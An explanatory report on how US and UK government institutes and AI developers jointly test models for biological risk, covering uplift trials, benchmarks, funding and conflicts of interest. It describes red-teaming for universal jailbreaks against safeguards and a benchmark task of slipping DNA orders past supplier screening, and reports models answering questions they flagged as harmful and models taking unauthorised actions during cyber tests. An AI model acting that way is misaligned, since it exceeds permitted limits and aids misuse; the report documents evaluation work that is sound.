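# How governments and AI developers test models for biological risk together, and the conflicts of interest this creates

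## What is a biosecurity evaluation of an AI model, and who takes part?

A biosecurity evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause biological harm, or whether the model's protections would stop that help. AI developers run these tests on their own models. Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain, also run them, often on the same models and with the developers' cooperation. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models answer questions, write computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own.

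Biosecurity evaluations of AI models focus on deliberate harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses "biosecurity" to mean preventing people from making, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents on purpose or without authority, and reserves "biosafety" for accidents in legitimate research.

States have done most of the work on biological weapons, because it takes trained people, money and equipment. An AI model that can explain, plan and troubleshoot might give an untrained person some of the help that once required an expert. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 study by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that abilities once confined to state programmes are already reaching new actors, and names cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation as causes alongside AI. In 2025, several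 developers added stronger safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Safeguards are protections such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account bans. Failing to rule out meaningful help is much weaker evidence of risk than finding it, and much of the dispute over these tests is about how far developers should treat the first result like the second.

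Biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge, materials and equipment serve both good and bad purposes, so nobody can solve the problem by removing biology from the models. Chan and colleagues note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models of proteins to predict which variants of the virus would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. A hostile laboratory might want the same predictions that a vaccine maker needs. Similarly, a student and someone who means harm can ask exactly the same question about growing a virus. Testers therefore have to judge how much a model's help would add to a bad actor's chances, and developers have to weigh that against the help everyone else would lose if the model refused.

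### The kinds of test

The cheapest test is a question set. Testers put hundreds of questions to a model, and a program, often another language model, marks the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends such tests as a baseline or first screen. It also lists their weaknesses. Testers who use automatic marking tend to choose questions a machine can mark, which may not measure what they wanted to know. The questions may also have appeared in a model's training data. And once every leading model scores near the maximum, testers can no longer use the set to distinguish between them.

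In a recent example from chemistry, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for both government and industry, worked with CAISI on 600 dual-use questions. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. The company told FedScoop that it kept the questions private because models learn widely circulated tests (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Even a well-made question set measures only what a model can put into an answer. Leading models have outscored virologists on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, but Chan and colleagues caution that such a score does not establish the ability to complete an experiment.

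Agent tasks come closer to real work. The tester gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a programming environment or a scientific database, and judges what it produces. In October 2026, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If an agent can copy a tool, restricting access to the original achieves little. Agent tasks cost more to build and run, and their results depend heavily on the tester's skill. A model can perform much better when it has software that lets it plan and call on tools, or when it has more computing power. UK AISI found that raising the usual cap on computing changed the ability it measured. A poor result may therefore reflect a weak model or poor "elicitation", the evaluators' term for getting the best out of a model.

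In expert probing, a specialist questions the model at length, follows up weak answers and judges whether the advice would work in practice. A good virologist will notice plausible errors that a marking scheme would miss. But the result is the opinion of a few people. An expert can say that an answer is correct, but it is much harder to tell from a conversation whether a novice could have acted on it or would have found the same information in a textbook. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* that red-teaming, in which testers play the adversary, usually lacks the controlled structure needed to estimate cause and effect reliably.

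Safeguard tests measure whether a model's protections hold when someone tries to get past them. They range from automated checks that a model refuses certain requests to long efforts by specialists. A very capable model with strong protections may be less dangerous than a moderately capable one with weak protections, so testers need to measure capability and safeguards separately. When a model refuses a request, testers learn that a safeguard worked but not what the model knows, so developers often give them a reduced-safeguard model, a version with its protections weakened or removed. Developers can also build in safeguards during training. UK AISI examined protein models whose developers had left sensitive data out of the training material, and judged the method effective and selective but not necessarily durable.

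The laboratory trial is the most realistic test and the most expensive. Participants do physical laboratory work, some with AI help and some without, on harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. Researchers have to recruit, train and supervise them, pay for bench space and wait for living material to grow. This can take months, and the developer may have already replaced the model by the time the results are ready.

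### Uplift

Laboratory trials measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with other available tools, such as web search. Suppose that 100 people with no biological training attempt the same harmless laboratory task. Fifty of them, chosen at random, can use only web search, while the other 50 can also use an AI model. If 10 people in the first group succeed (20 per cent) and 20 in the second do (40 per cent), the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a doubling of the success rate.

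A model can double the success rate and still add little in absolute terms. Had the rates been 1 per cent and 2 per cent, the gain would have been a single percentage point. Sample size also affects how precisely a trial can measure uplift. With 50 people in each group, the usual 95 per cent margin of error puts the true uplift between about 2 and 38 percentage points. With 15 in each group and the same success rates, the range is roughly minus 12 to plus 52, so the trial cannot rule out that the model had no effect or even lowered the success rate.

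Researchers need the first group to measure uplift. If 20 of the 50 people with the model succeed and 20 of the 50 with only a web search do too, the measured uplift is zero, even though the result for the people with the model might seem alarming on its own.

Keeping the comparison valid is difficult. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies, six of them on biology. The 16 studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The problems interviewees described included developers changing a model during a study and control groups having easy access to chatbots of their own. One interviewee described confusion about what a trial is for. It measures how well people use a model now, but someone deciding whether to release the model wants to know how well people will use it after a few years of practice.

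How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers, while specialists mostly gain speed. They want evaluators to report uplift separately for each group of users.

Even the word is unsettled. FedScoop defines uplift as help beyond what a person already knows, which would count a fact that any search engine could have supplied. The comparison with other tools would not count it, and so it gives the lower figure. Official guidance on method is still at the draft stage: comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) are open until February 2027. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.)

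### Why biology is harder to test than computer security

The same institutes also test whether models can break into computer systems, which is easier to test because the whole attack happens on computers. Testers can build a simulated network and watch whether a model completes an attack on it from start to finish. They can repeat the test as often as the budget allows and use a program to check the result. UK AISI has run such tests on many models, and reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from end to end. Simulation has limits here too. An interviewee who worked on a computer security study described doubts to Paskov and colleagues about whether its test environments were realistic enough.

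Testers cannot responsibly run the whole task of making a biological weapon, because the dangerous part is physical and the last steps would amount to making one. They test parts of the task or substitutes for it, then infer how much a model would help with the whole. They have to extend that inference from digital to physical work, which relies heavily on tacit knowledge that people learn by practice and seldom write down. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI help has so far appeared mainly in digital tasks and that hands-on work remains a substantial barrier. They also describe laboratory robots that follow instructions from AI models, which may lower that barrier.

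Secrecy makes the results harder to check, because outsiders often cannot see the questions, the marking or the details of the set-up. But publishing an account of a biological test can itself draw attention to a route to harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* weighs this risk against the benefits of openness and proposes a three-tiered approach to reporting that withholds some information from the public.

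### Who takes part

The developers are the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They decide when to release a model and which safeguards to apply, and they do much of the testing themselves.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the US Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a shift towards the potential of commercial AI, though the center would continue to test for safety and vulnerabilities. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reports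 in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government had by then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term some experts call more aspirational than accurate.

The centre's purpose has changed along with its name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its duties now include unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks", such as those to biosecurity. It is also meant to be industry's main point of contact in government and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries.

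The TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) connects CAISI with the agencies that know about weapons and disease. When it started in November 2024, its members included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

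UK AISI, the British counterpart, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. It agreed in April 2024 to test models with the American institute, and late that year the two jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

Outside evaluators are testers that are neither developers nor government bodies. They include RAND, a research organisation that has studied both biological risk and the methods of uplift trials, and Scale AI, which has its own set of chemistry questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, has published classifications of biological tests and of safeguards, drawing on experts from inside and outside its member firms.

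### What a conflict of interest is

Someone has a conflict of interest when they must judge a matter and stand to gain or lose from the judgment. A surveyor has one if the seller of a house pays for the inspection and the surveyor hopes for more work from that seller. The survey may still be accurate. Anyone can establish the conflict by asking who pays, but to show that the survey itself is biased, somebody has to inspect the house again.

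A conflict of interest is not proof of bias, and a tester with nothing at stake can still get the answer wrong. The conflict matters most where a judgment leaves room for choice and other people cannot easily check it. Both are true of biological testing. Somebody must decide which harmless task stands in for the dangerous one, how hard to push the model, whom to recruit and how large an uplift is worth worrying about. Competent people could defend several answers to each question, some more convenient for the tester than others, and hardly anyone else can check the result because so much of the detail stays secret.

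## How do governments and developers test a model together, and what does each contribute?

Joint testing is voluntary in the United States and Britain. Developers can decline to let CAISI or UK AISI test their models, as Anthropic did with UK AISI in September 2026. Officials have released little about their agreements with developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic have described the work in enough detail to follow a round of testing from start to finish.

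### What the agreements cover

In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the main terms. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. It and each company would study how to measure the models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

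CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect orders from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 programme for AI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for evaluations before and after release and allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that the developers had still not released. NIST did not break these down by subject, so it is unclear how many dealt with biology.

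The stated aims changed between the two announcements. In 2024 the institute wrote mostly about safety research and ways to reduce risk. In 2026 NIST listed information sharing, "voluntary product improvements", and a clear government understanding of AI capabilities and the state of international competition in AI.

UK AISI also describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, it says the work is meant to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help leading developers make their systems more secure.

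NIST announced the American terms only in outline. It did not say how long before a release the developer must hand over a model, which models count as "major", or what happens if a company disputes a finding. The amount of time could determine which tests are possible, because testers with a week can run a question set but not a laboratory trial.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the Trump administration's voluntary AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

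### From choosing a model to releasing it

Testers and developers first agree on which version of the model to test. A developer may have a version with full safeguards, others with some safeguards switched off, and a "helpful-only" version that follows instructions without the usual refusals. NIST reports that developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards.

Testers learn most when they have more than one version of a model. Suppose a version with reduced safeguards answers 80 out of 100 sensitive questions correctly, while the version meant for the public refuses 97 of them and answers three. Comparing the two shows that the model has the knowledge and that the safeguards block most of it. A tester with only the public version could not tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the safeguards were blocking it.

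The developer then decides how much else to share. At a minimum, testers can type questions into the model as a customer would. They can work much faster if they also know how the safeguards are built and can see how close each attempt came to triggering them.

Some of the testing may happen in classified settings. If a question draws on secret knowledge of how a hostile group works, sending it to a company's ordinary servers could expose that knowledge. This secrecy likely means that a developer sometimes learns that its model did badly without learning exactly what the testers asked. Specialists from other agencies can join CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

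Testers report their findings to the company in private, which gives it time to fix weaknesses before anyone can exploit them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Biological safeguards take longer to fix because the developer may have to retrain the filters and check that they still let ordinary biology questions through, and the testers then have to test them again.

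How much the public learns about joint tests has varied. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published an overview (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*) and a longer technical report on their joint test of o1, with findings for each subject they tested. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed an account from several unnamed people that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST still publishes guidance on methods, such as its draft on uplift studies.

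UK AISI publishes more. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

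The developer decides whether to release the model. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and CAISI's agreements refer only to voluntary improvements. But American officials seem to have some influence in practice. Mythos 5, a later model, went only to selected US organisations after a US government review, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a review of the most capable models.

The developer can also refuse a test. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Mythos 5.1 lets vetted users do sensitive biology and cybersecurity work that Anthropic's generally available version blocks, so a biosecurity tester would want to see it early. A later test could still find problems, but only after the launch.

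Ticong could not establish why Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 differently. A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported that models in its computer security tests took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 involved Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's safeguards against cyberattacks. Investigators found no real-world harm, and Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment. It is unclear whether the episode influenced the decision on Mythos 5.1, but it shows that testing with reduced safeguards carries its own risk, because testers run a more dangerous system than customers get.

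### The 2025 tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's account is more useful on biology. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and continued through the release of both products that summer.

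OpenAI gave the British testers unreleased prototypes of safeguards, models with reduced safeguards, and its internal rules on what counts as biological misuse. The testers could also read the step-by-step reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off some protections during the tests, including its system for banning accounts, so that the testers could examine one part at a time. The safeguards work in layers, so if a harmful answer gets through, the developer needs to know whether the model should have refused, a monitor should have caught the answer, or the company should have banned the account sooner.

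The testers were looking for "universal jailbreaks", single methods that defeat the safeguards across many different requests. Somebody with a universal jailbreak could get help at every stage of a project, whereas an oddly worded question that gets past the safeguards once yields only one answer.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI addressed some by changing the product's engineering, some by correcting how it enforced its policies, and some by training its filters further. It also corrected product settings that had let harmful material pass unchecked. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI tested again after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

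According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the whole system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal method, and their attempts set off many warnings. A real attacker who set off that many would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

That is decent evidence that the safeguards improved, but much weaker evidence that they were good enough. The count of "more than a dozen" depends on how long and how hard the testers looked, and it is not an estimate of how many weaknesses remained. The testers also had inside information and no fear of a ban, so they could find failures that an outsider might never reach. But OpenAI's point about warnings and bans assumes that its staff or systems would act on the warnings in time, and the tests could not confirm this because the banning system was switched off for the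 testers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. These classifiers are filters meant to detect and stop attempts to get around a model's protections. Anthropic did not single out biology in this account or say how many weaknesses the institutes found in total, and it credited the findings to them jointly, so UK AISI's share is hard to judge.

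Anthropic gave its testers models at every level of protection, from none to full, along with the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, the detailed rules on forbidden content, and the filters' live scores. During critical periods the teams were in daily contact. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and improved its detection of others. One was serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of problem. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using another recent finding to improve the filters.

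Both companies concluded that long collaborations find more problems than one-off tests before a launch do. This is plausible because a team that already understands the safeguards does not have to start again with each model. It also means the best-informed testers are those who have worked most closely with the developer.

The public has learned about these tests mostly from the companies. UK AISI's statement referred readers to the two companies' accounts and gave no count of its own, and NIST did much the same. CyberScoop's independent article, *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, drew on the same two accounts. It also reported that the companies had shared training data, which neither company listed. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how leading models are trained, so CyberScoop's description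 was probably too broad.

The repairs of 2025 did not prevent weaknesses in later models. By May 2026, UK AISI had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested. Its testers had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. That test concerned computer security, so it cannot be compared directly with the biological tests of the year before.

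### DualChem, a test built by a company with government advice

Scale AI and CAISI divided the work differently for DualChem, the set of 600 private chemistry questions. Instead of testing a developer's safeguards, the government, through CAISI, helped Scale AI, an outside company, build the test, and Scale AI then ran it. DualChem covers chemistry rather than biology, but the partners have been unusually open about who did what.

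They signed a research and development agreement in February 2025 that let them do the research jointly. When Scale AI announced the partnership, it described a wider plan. Developers of any size could have Scale test a model once, then choose whether to share the results with government institutes in several countries. Governments would not have to pay to build all the testing capacity themselves.

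Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company asked the government which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. CAISI and other government specialists advised on the scope of the test and the categories of question. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, developed the questions. Scale then tested more than 30 models and published the findings in October 2026, 20 months after the agreement. Fenkell said analysing the report and making policy remained the government's job.

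*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the models answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and that the best reached about 67 per cent. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32 per cent alone and about 48 per cent with a model's help.

The gain of 16 percentage points may overstate the uplift over other tools if the people without a model could not search the web. Sehwag does not say in the announcement whether they could. The assisted participants also scored about the same as the average model did alone, as one would expect if many of them passed on the model's answers, but the announcement does not show whether they did.

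The models often identified a question as potentially harmful and answered it anyway. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that she had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but that they did not. The models' ratings of each question's seriousness also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. This suggests that developers need to do more than teach a model to recognise dangerous questions if they want it to refuse them.

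Scale published these results several months after the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing capability reports, so an outside partner may be able to publish work that a government tester cannot. Scale also sells testing, and Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could build more sets like this one in any area the government cares about.

### What each side brings

A developer's biologists can judge whether a model's answer is correct, but they are much less likely to know where real weapons programmes got stuck or what a particular hostile group has been trying to buy. Anthropic names intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how) among the skills that governments bring. Government specialists may know exactly which kind of help would be dangerous but have no way to find out whether an unreleased model can give it.

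| What a joint test needs | Who brings it | Why the other side needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased and reduced-safeguard models | Developer | Government testers cannot examine a model before release unless the developer lets them in |
| Usage data | Developer | Records of real conversations show what people ask for and how often safeguards block harmless requests |
| Engineers | Developer | Government testers can report a weakness, but the developer's staff have to repair it |
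| Computing power | Developer | Testers who run a model on too little computing may underestimate it |
| Threat knowledge | Government | Developers need to know which kinds of help would matter most to an attacker |
| Cleared specialists | Government | People with security clearance can read secret material and turn it into a test |
| Secure laboratories and computer systems | Government | Testers can work there with sensitive material without exposing it |
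| Public authority | Government | Officials can warn other agencies and make rules that bind every company |

The last row needs a qualification. Public authority belongs to ministers, legislators and agencies with legal powers, and UK AISI can only advise them.

A filter for nuclear misuse combined the two kinds of knowledge. Anthropic worked on it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, and then used it on real conversations with Claude. Anthropic reported that early data suggested the filter worked well, and planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The company would have had trouble judging by itself which nuclear questions were dangerous, and the government needed the company's help to try the filter on Claude's users.

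The AI Action Plan puts CAISI in charge of evaluating the most capable models for national security risks, including biological ones, together with developers and with agencies that have biological expertise. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomes this but warns against staffing the work with generalists. It recommends that agencies recruit AI experts who know biology, or biologists who know AI. Such people are scarce, and developers are also trying to hire them.

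### Money and staff

CAISI's budget is small for its job. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This was part of $55 million for NIST's research and measurement work on AI, out of $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). In that letter, members of Congress asked for full funding of NIST's AI work the following year.

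UK AISI has about eight times as much, according to ABC News, which would be roughly $80 million a year. The New York Times reports £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing but doesn't say over what period. That sum would last about six years at $80 million a year, so it probably covers several years of work.

The British institute employs about 100 people, while ABC News calls CAISI "tiny". If CAISI spent its whole $10 million on salaries at the British institute's usual maximum of £145,000 (about $195,000), it could pay about 50 people and would have nothing left for computing or laboratory work.

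Even the better-funded institute cannot pay its staff what they could earn elsewhere. Many of them turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, and some describe their time in government as a "tour of duty". These people may not stay long, and when they leave, they take their experience of past tests with them.

A bill before Congress would double CAISI's funding. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for the bill, which would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift a limit on the number of technical experts it could hire. OpenAI has also argued for a stronger CAISI, saying that no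 individual state can fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access.

With so little money, the choice of tests matters. Hopkins argues that CAISI should concentrate on pandemics. Developers already run long, expensive series of biological tests, and she doubts that a government body could sustain dozens of its own. It might also spend its effort on lesser dangers. She proposes deciding which outcomes would be worst, working out which model abilities could lead to them, and building tests for those abilities. The drawback is that CAISI would then depend on the developers' own testing for everything else.

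CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, had by then helped manage the centre for about six months. Losing three senior officials would be a significant loss for a centre of its size in the short term, but some observers told ABC News that working closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

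The White House had already lost much of its expertise in biology. At the end of the Biden administration, about 30 people there worked on biosecurity, coordinating the agencies that deal with biological hazards and advising senior officials on the science. The Trump administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which summarised an August 2026 Washington Post investigation. The administration also closed the White House's pandemic office and a health security unit on the National Security Council. It broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that dealt with biological threats.

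The administration reopened the pandemic office in the spring of 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In August it was starting a new initiative with its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. A White House official told the Washington Post that the commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing" and that the Biden administration's policy had been limited. The official did not answer questions about staffing. Experts who spoke to the newspaper thought reopening the office was not enough.

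These cuts affect joint testing because knowledge of threats is the main thing a government has that a developer lacks. Secret files are of little use to testers without people who can read them, see which details matter and turn them into a test. The agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce still employ such people, so the government has not lost this ability altogether. But a White House with few biologists will find it harder to decide what the agencies should test first, or to judge what a worrying result means.

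Some of the government's information about biological risk comes from the developers. OpenAI invited more than 50 government experts to a meeting on biodefence in July 2025, and by August 2026 it had held several briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies. It has also worked with the administration on providing Rosalind, a special version of GPT for biodefence. Officials have good reason to listen to OpenAI because it knows its models better than anyone in government, but they also need enough experts of their own to tell when the company is wrong.

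## What have the tests shown about biological risk, and what can they not show?

AI models now outscore trained biologists on many computer-based tasks. But in the largest public laboratory trial, novices who could use AI models did no better on the main measure than novices who had only the internet. That trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published one of similar size with the stronger models of 2026. So developers are deciding how to protect their newest models without direct evidence of what a novice could do with them in a laboratory.

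### Tests on a computer

Models still seem better at parts of a biology project than at the whole. UK AISI has found that they answer biology questions better than before but struggle to design a plasmid from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

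In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) measured some of the parts separately. They set three tasks for AI agents: designing pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join, writing software for a laboratory robot to join them, and getting a DNA order past the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. They ran eight models ten times on each task. For comparison, they recruited biologists who could program and had doctorates or similar industry experience.

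The biologists did badly, averaging 33 per cent on the design task, 22 per cent on the screening task and 20 per cent on the robot task. Between nine and 13 people attempted each task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores on the robot task. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the design task after a correction for refusals, because it refused more than half of the attempts. Models did worst on the screening task, which has no published method to follow.

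Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on every task. But three of the eight models refused all attempts at the screening task and a fourth refused more than 90 per cent, so the comparison on that task depends mostly on the other four. The experts lost marks for programming mistakes as well as biological ones, and the models did better partly because they can combine biology and programming, which few people can. The experts also averaged about five hours an attempt (175 hours in total), which was the limit, so some would probably have done better with more time.

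The researchers then tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the instructions, while a human assistant photographed the equipment, told the model where the materials were and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. The job was routine and used a commercial kit, but the assistant did not correct the code, so at least some laboratory work no longer requires manual skill if a robot is available. RAND researchers found that AI agents can also take the first steps in using specialist biological software, which could lower the expertise it requires (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*).

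Testing people with a model can give a different result from testing the model by itself. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked either with AI or without it. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI, with a 95 per cent range of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four question sets that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts without it. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

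The scores are less impressive than the multiple suggests, because the novices got most answers wrong even with AI. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study, puts their accuracy at about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it. Those figures give a ratio of about 3.4, which doesn't match the published multiple, presumably because the latter adjusts for differences between people and questions. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. Still, there is little doubt that the models helped, because the range for the multiple starts at 2.63. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

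### Novices in the laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 to test whether novices could turn a model's advice into laboratory results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio helped fund the work.

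Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them a stocked laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) succeeded. The usual margin of error on that difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better, so a large absolute gain is unlikely, at least for these people and these models. The relative effect is much less certain because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues' range for the ratio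 of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

AI seemed to help with some of the work. In the AI group 69 per cent of people grew the cells, against 55 per cent in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 per cent, a statistically significant difference, although people who stay in a trial may differ from those who drop out. AI users finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the later tasks, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group than the internet group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

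Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' opinion of the models fell during the trial. Forty per cent of the AI users never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

The participants' notebooks suggest that bad advice was an obstacle, as well as a lack of practical skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a new analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation that also led the work on ABC-Bench. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for the DNA task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21 per cent) succeeded, which suggested that the lab work was the problem. But many had requested several materials, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong DNA and four more used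 the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41 per cent) did.

Better advice might not have brought everyone up to 41 per cent, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that 2025 models made. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but someone still has to run one to find out.

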